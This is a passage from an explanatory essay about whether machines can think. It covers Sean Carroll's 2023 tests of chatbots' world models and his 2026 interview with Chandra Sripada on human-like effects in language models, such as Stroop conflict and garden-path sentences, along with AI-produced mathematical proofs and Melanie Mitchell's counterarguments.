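None of these contributors based a denial on an immaterial soul. Gelernter, Arikha and Chalupa treated the mind as bodily, which is close to Carroll's premise. Derman came nearest to rejecting physicalism, because he would not accept matter as the cause of mind without a convincing demonstration. Kauffman rejected a mind made only of classical physics and thought consciousness might be a basic part of the universe. Trehub, Brooks, Schank and the two Dysons took no position on physicalism in their answers. Carroll's premise settles little about computers. For example, the physicist Lee Smolin (2015), another contributor, was a naturalist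 and so thought that a machine must be able to have a mind. But in *Our Concept Of Nature* he doubted that the brain only runs algorithms specified in advance.

### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Two recent results in mathematics test these denials. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force and that the result solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof did not properly credit the earlier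 human work it rests on.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the permanent of a square grid of numbers, a sum like the better-known determinant but without its minus signs. A computer can calculate a determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the grid's size. The proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this his field's most important result of the year so far.

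AI had done mathematics long before 2026. Gelernter's father, Herbert, led an IBM project in the 1950s whose computer excelled at high-school geometry, according to Time's *Encounters with the Archgenius*. In 2026, by contrast, nobody had an answer for the computer to reproduce. The systems drew on earlier human work but had to find arguments that mathematicians had not found.

This is awkward for Brooks, who thought in 2015 that people were grossly overestimating what machines could do then and in the next few decades. The chess programs he described could not explain why a move was good, whereas a proof shows why a theorem is true, so machines have gone well beyond that kind of performance, at least in mathematics. But a proof checker confirms only that each step follows from the earlier ones, and it would accept the same proof from a person, an LLM or someone who typed it by chance. Proving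 theorems also doesn't test whether a machine could feed a baby.

Freeman Dyson's disbelief proved mistaken within twelve years if thinking includes working out a new proof, but the proofs do not count against him if he meant conscious thought. A newspaper column by Sheizaf Rafaeli, which Edge reproduced, reported that Chalupa doubted machines would be capable of abstract thought. The proofs refute that claim, but Chalupa's own answer does not contain it. He expected computers to do "more and more things better than humans", and his doubts were about consciousness and a self. The proofs do show that engineers can build a machine with one remarkable ability of the human brain without copying its circuits.

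Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argued in October that intelligence alone is not enough for conscious experience. Understanding is harder to classify, because some people use the word for an ability to explain and use an idea, and others for something that a conscious person has. The headline of an interview with Seth by Rotkiewicz (2026), *Halucynuję, więc jestem*, described current models as undoubtedly intelligent but probably understanding nothing, which makes sense only if understanding is more than ability.

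In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) doubts both the claim that "of course AI is not conscious" and the claim that "your AI is probably already conscious". He thinks the recent advances in mathematics are a reason to study AI systems with the methods of psychology, since these systems have developed capacities that people until recently firmly associated with the human mind.

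## What has Carroll said about AI since 2015, and what changed his mind?

In November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carroll (2023) argued in *AI Thinks Different*, an episode of his podcast Mindscape, that LLMs do not think as people do. He said that claims that artificial general intelligence was close were "completely wrong", using the term to mean AI with the capacities and tendencies of a human being. As a physicalist, he still saw nothing in consciousness or human reasoning that a computer could not in principle duplicate. He added that he was no expert on AI and would change his mind if someone told him why he was wrong, and less than three years later he had partly changed it.

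### The 2023 case against LLMs

Carroll's main claim was that LLMs have no world model, meaning a representation inside the program that corresponds to physical reality, for instance to the fact that space has three dimensions. Engineers train LLMs to produce plausible text, not to model physical reality. He allowed that modelling the world might be the best way to produce plausible text, and that an LLM might have learned to do so without being trained to. He thought that would be a remarkable discovery, but he saw no evidence of it. He did not count human-sounding answers as evidence, because LLMs are trained to produce them whether or not they have a world model.

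So he looked for questions that a program would get wrong if it only strung together words that usually go together. He asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself by picking up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands if he had used it yesterday to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. The pan would have cooled overnight, so the answer is no. ChatGPT replied that picking up a skillet that had "recently been used" to bake a pizza could cause severe burns, and described first-, second- and third-degree burns. Carroll explained that most writing about bare hands and hot pans warns of burns, and that "yesterday" was just one word in the middle of the sentence.

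ChatGPT's answer fits Carroll's explanation well, since it changed "yesterday" to "recently" and so lost the one detail that mattered. But a system that represents the cooling of pans perfectly well could still miss a word. Some people Carroll told about the question said they would have got it wrong too. He replied that GPT, unlike people, does not make silly mistakes out of laziness, but his reply already depends on an assumption about how GPT works. A better test would vary the time in the question, from five minutes ago to last year, and check whether the warnings stop.

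His favourite example was chess on a board whose opposite edges are joined, so that a piece can leave one side and return on the other. He asked GPT-4 whether white or black would generally win. The two kings start next to each other on such a board, and Carroll said that white wins immediately by taking the black king. GPT-4's long answer discussed altered strategies but did not mention any of this. Listeners then disputed Carroll's own answer. One pointed out that white begins in check from three black pieces and cannot escape, so black wins. Another said that the starting position is illegal. GPT-4's answer still missed something that Carroll and these listeners all saw, but their disagreement shows how easily people who understand chess can go wrong on an unfamiliar version of it. Carroll said that none of his examples was definitive.

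Carroll also argued that, besides a world model, LLMs lack anything like hunger, pain or boredom, which signal to a living thing that its internal state needs correcting. ChatGPT did not get annoyed if he opened it and typed nothing, but a class of students would if he stood in front of them in silence. For the same reason, he thought it misleading to apply words like "intelligence" and "values" to LLMs. He argued that an instruction to make paperclips is not a value, because human values grow out of the preferences of creatures that evolved to stay alive.

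Carroll thought the real discovery was how easy it had been to mimic the way people talk without thinking as they do. He said this might be because people are computationally simpler than they suppose, or because they run mostly on autopilot and keep their complexity in reserve. He also guessed that LLMs might not achieve the insights of cutting-edge research on any reasonable timescale, but added, "Or maybe they do, I don't know." The mathematical proofs of 2026 suggest that LLMs can achieve such insights.

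### Why mistakes stopped being decisive

In August 2026 Carroll interviewed Chandra Sripada, a professor of philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan. In his introduction, Carroll said he had always admitted that LLMs might have rediscovered human ways of thinking. But they made mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry", and he had taken this as very good evidence that they had not. Leaders of the AI industry had never persuaded him otherwise, because they were experts in computing and not in cognition. Sripada worked on both, and he brought evidence from experiments that psychologists use on people. Carroll found him "very persuasive" and said the episode had "shifted my credences in important ways".

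Sripada attributed the "strawberry" miscount to the fact that LLMs rarely deal with letters. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words or large pieces of words, and the model receives each token as a unit. Someone who had only heard the word might also struggle to say how many Rs it has. The miscount is therefore very little evidence about the model's reasoning, because it reflects the form of the input.

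Carroll then gave an example of a mistake that tokens do not explain. If a man is 500 feet from a car wash and wants to get his car washed, should he walk or drive? LLMs tell him to walk, although the car has to be there. Sripada admitted that he had been about to say the same. One professor's slip is only an anecdote, but like the skillet question, it raises the possibility that a mistake looks inhuman only because nobody has checked how often people make it.

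### Human-like effects in language, memory and vision

Sripada put more weight on effects that psychologists had documented, and partly explained, decades before LLMs existed. One involves what linguists call garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell." Readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", because they interpret the sentence word by word and commit too early. The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. According to Sripada, LLMs have trouble with such sentences too.

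People who hear a list of words and try to repeat it remember the first and last items best. Recalling one word also brings its neighbours to mind, especially the one that came next. Sripada said that LLMs show the same pattern with words in their prompts.

Sripada also described visual search, in which people spot a green L among red Ls immediately but have to check items one by one when the L is among red Ls and green Ts, because only the combination of colour and shape identifies it. He said that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, reproduce this difference, though he did not say what in a model corresponds to a person's search time.

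He argued that since psychologists know some of the mechanisms behind these effects in people, finding the same effects in LLMs is evidence of similar mechanisms. This doesn't always follow. "Raced" is far more common as a main verb than in the sense it has here, so any system that has learned which words usually follow which will give "fell" a low probability, however it analyses grammar. Sripada himself said that counting similarities in behaviour would not get researchers far and that they had to look inside the models.

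Carroll, who outlines a book before he writes it, had asked how a program that writes one word at a time could plan. Sripada described an experiment at Anthropic in which a model had to continue a rhyme about seeing a carrot and having to grab it. The researchers examined the model's internal processing and found that it had settled on "rabbit" as the last word of the next line before it wrote the words leading up to it. A model can therefore plan ahead while writing word by word, although a line of verse requires much less planning than a book.

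Richard Lewis, a Michigan psychologist and linguist who wrote a paper with Sripada on these similarities, has studied what happens inside language models as they process text. People slow down when they read the ungrammatical sentence "The problem in the classrooms were solved by..." because the plural "were" makes them consider "classrooms" as its subject. An LLM's attention mechanism also gives weight to "classrooms" in this sentence, but stays on "problem" if the verb is "was". Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that these internal patterns predict how long readers' eyes rest on particular words, though nobody trained the models to do that.

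*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) also supports this. Earlier research had found that larger models matched human reading less well than smaller ones. LLMs process text in a series of layers, and this study took next-word predictions from the inner layers as well as the final one. Predictions from the inner layers of larger models matched human data at least as well as the predictions of smaller models did. Earlier layers corresponded more closely to how long people looked at a word, which is a fast measure, and later layers to slower signals such as the N400, an electrical response in the brain.

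### Fast and slow processing

Sripada was most excited by a parallel with dual-process theory, which divides human thought into fast, automatic responses and slow, effortful ones. An LLM stores facts in its weights, the numbers set by training, and can produce "Michael Jordan plays basketball" almost directly. It can also pick up a new pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. After "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian", it completes "Marie Curie is" with a nationality instead of her profession. Sripada counted this use of the prompt as slow processing, along with the intermediate steps that newer models write out before they answer.

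Psychologists study the conflict between the two with the Stroop task. A person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that "red" comes to mind first, and the person has to suppress it. Sripada's laboratory made a text version for Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. The prompt was "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is...", which the model would normally complete with "red". The researchers then added a rule before the prompt that swapped red and blue, making "blue" the correct answer.

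They found some pathways in the model that produced the habitual answer and others that applied the rule against it. Further training that strengthened the habit had the effects they predicted. Making the rule very long, which would also burden a person, weakened the model's use of the rule and hurt its performance only where rule and habit conflicted. Sripada gave no effect sizes in the interview. He said that in 2010 he would have said evolution built the two systems into the brain, but he now thinks learning to predict can produce both.

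Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, had already found something similar with images. People do better on a conflicting Stroop trial when the previous trial also conflicted, and so did 12 of the 13 models Hu tested. In one model, Hu found a group of internal features that responded to conflict. Disabling them significantly increased Stroop errors but had little effect when word and colour agreed. This is better evidence than matching scores because it connects the behaviour to a particular part of the model, but it does not show that the human brain handles conflict in the same way.

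Other Stroop results look much less human. *CogBattery*, a set of psychological tests for language models, compares many models with people. *CogBattery* (2026) reports the following accuracy:

| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% |

On conflicting trials, the models answered with the written word instead of its colour 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The gap was smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters, so model size may explain part of it. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, a study in *PNAS Nexus* found that models named 60% of the colours correctly in lists of ten conflicting words, but less than 20% in lists of forty. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) interpreted failures on longer lists as a sign that the architecture of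 LLMs lacks executive control, the ability to suppress a habit in order to pursue a goal.

Models and people therefore share the conflict between habit and instruction, but most models resolve it far worse than people do. The results also depend on which model researchers test. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) examined how seeing a word before affects a model's later response to it. When the researchers removed the model's earlier answers from the prompt, models trained only on prediction still benefited from the repetition, at about 15% of the full effect. In models trained further to follow instructions, the repetition now interfered. The version of Gemma 2B that Sripada's laboratory used was trained only on prediction, so its results may not carry over to the chatbots Carroll had been questioning.

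### What the engineers built in

Sripada drew another parallel with production systems, models that psychologists have long used to describe the mind. A production system has a stored description of the current situation and a large set of if-then rules that change the description. A tea-making robot of this kind would fill the kettle if it was empty and boil the water if it was cold. If someone dropped ice into the kettle, the robot would boil the water again, though nobody had planned for that.

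LLMs are organised similarly. Each layer passes on what it received from the previous one, plus a small change whose size depends on how well certain features match. Carroll suggested that LLMs had reinvented human strategies just by predicting what comes next, but Sripada corrected him. Engineers designed the layers to pass information on because deep networks trained badly when they didn't. They arrived at the idea independently of the psychologists, so the resemblance is interesting but isn't something LLMs learned.

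### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the opposing case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). The piece appeared ten days after Carroll's episode, but its hosts were recording in July, so she was probably not responding to Sripada. She said that the way AI systems learn and reason is "really different from the way humans do it", and that researchers too rarely run the controlled experiments that could show what the systems are doing.

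Mitchell's cautionary tale was Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed if he could not see the questioner or if the questioner did not know the answer. In her modern example, an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams could do so without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. Like Brooks in 2015, Mitchell separates performance from competence. She asks researchers to vary their tests, look for other explanations and study the failures.

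List recall shows why, since quite different processes can produce a similar recall curve. The advantage for the first and last items looks the same in models and people, but *CogBattery* also counted how many words each remembered. On the first attempt at a list of 16 words, models recalled 13.5 on average and people 7.2. People then improved with repetition, but models did not. The likely reason is that the list remains available in the model's prompt, while a person has to memorize it.

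Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that similar language does not imply similar cognitive architecture. He worries that people who hear LLMs talk like humans will conclude that humans think like LLMs, which is the reverse of the usual inference. Behaviour can still be evidence of mechanism, and it is stronger evidence when the shared effect is odd and specific, survives changes to the test, and disappears when researchers disable the part of the model they think is responsible.

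There is also a reason to expect some convergence. Sripada cited a hypothesis by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins that harder problems have fewer solutions, so different systems that solve the same hard problem tend to end up alike. He called this speculative. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument, that a feature of human cognition may be a general principle of intelligence if it also emerges in systems shaped by different pressures. But the pressures on an LLM are not entirely different from those on humans, because it learns from text that people wrote.

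On learning, Sripada conceded much of Mitchell's point. He estimated that a child needs about 100 million tokens of language to become fluent and an LLM 100 to 300 billion, and called this "an embarrassment for my position". He replied that two minds could acquire their contents in different ways and still end up similarly organized. That is possible, but how LLMs reason once they are trained remains in dispute. Sripada did not claim to have settled this, and said he had emphasized one side because listeners were likely to know the other. Carroll had changed his credences, and said they would shift back if the evidence did.

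### What he changed and what he kept

The interview was most relevant to Carroll's claim that LLMs sound human without thinking like humans. It was a weaker answer to his complaint about world models, because an LLM could have trouble with the same sentences as a person and still not represent how a pan cools. He also said that human-like cognition would not make LLMs conscious or "responsible moral agents".

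None of this conflicts with the 2015 essay, because Carroll did not say there which man-made machines would come to think, or when. He could believe that a man-made machine can think, doubt that a particular one will, and later change his mind about that one.

Carroll may have moved in the other direction on consciousness. In 2023 he thought a computer could in principle duplicate it. In 2026 he described Seth's emphasis on living bodies as close to his own thinking, and said that metabolism "could at least plausibly be really important for consciousness". Sripada said that Carroll had once been attracted to the idea that consciousness depends on a system's functional organisation and not on what the system is made of, and "may have moved away" from it.
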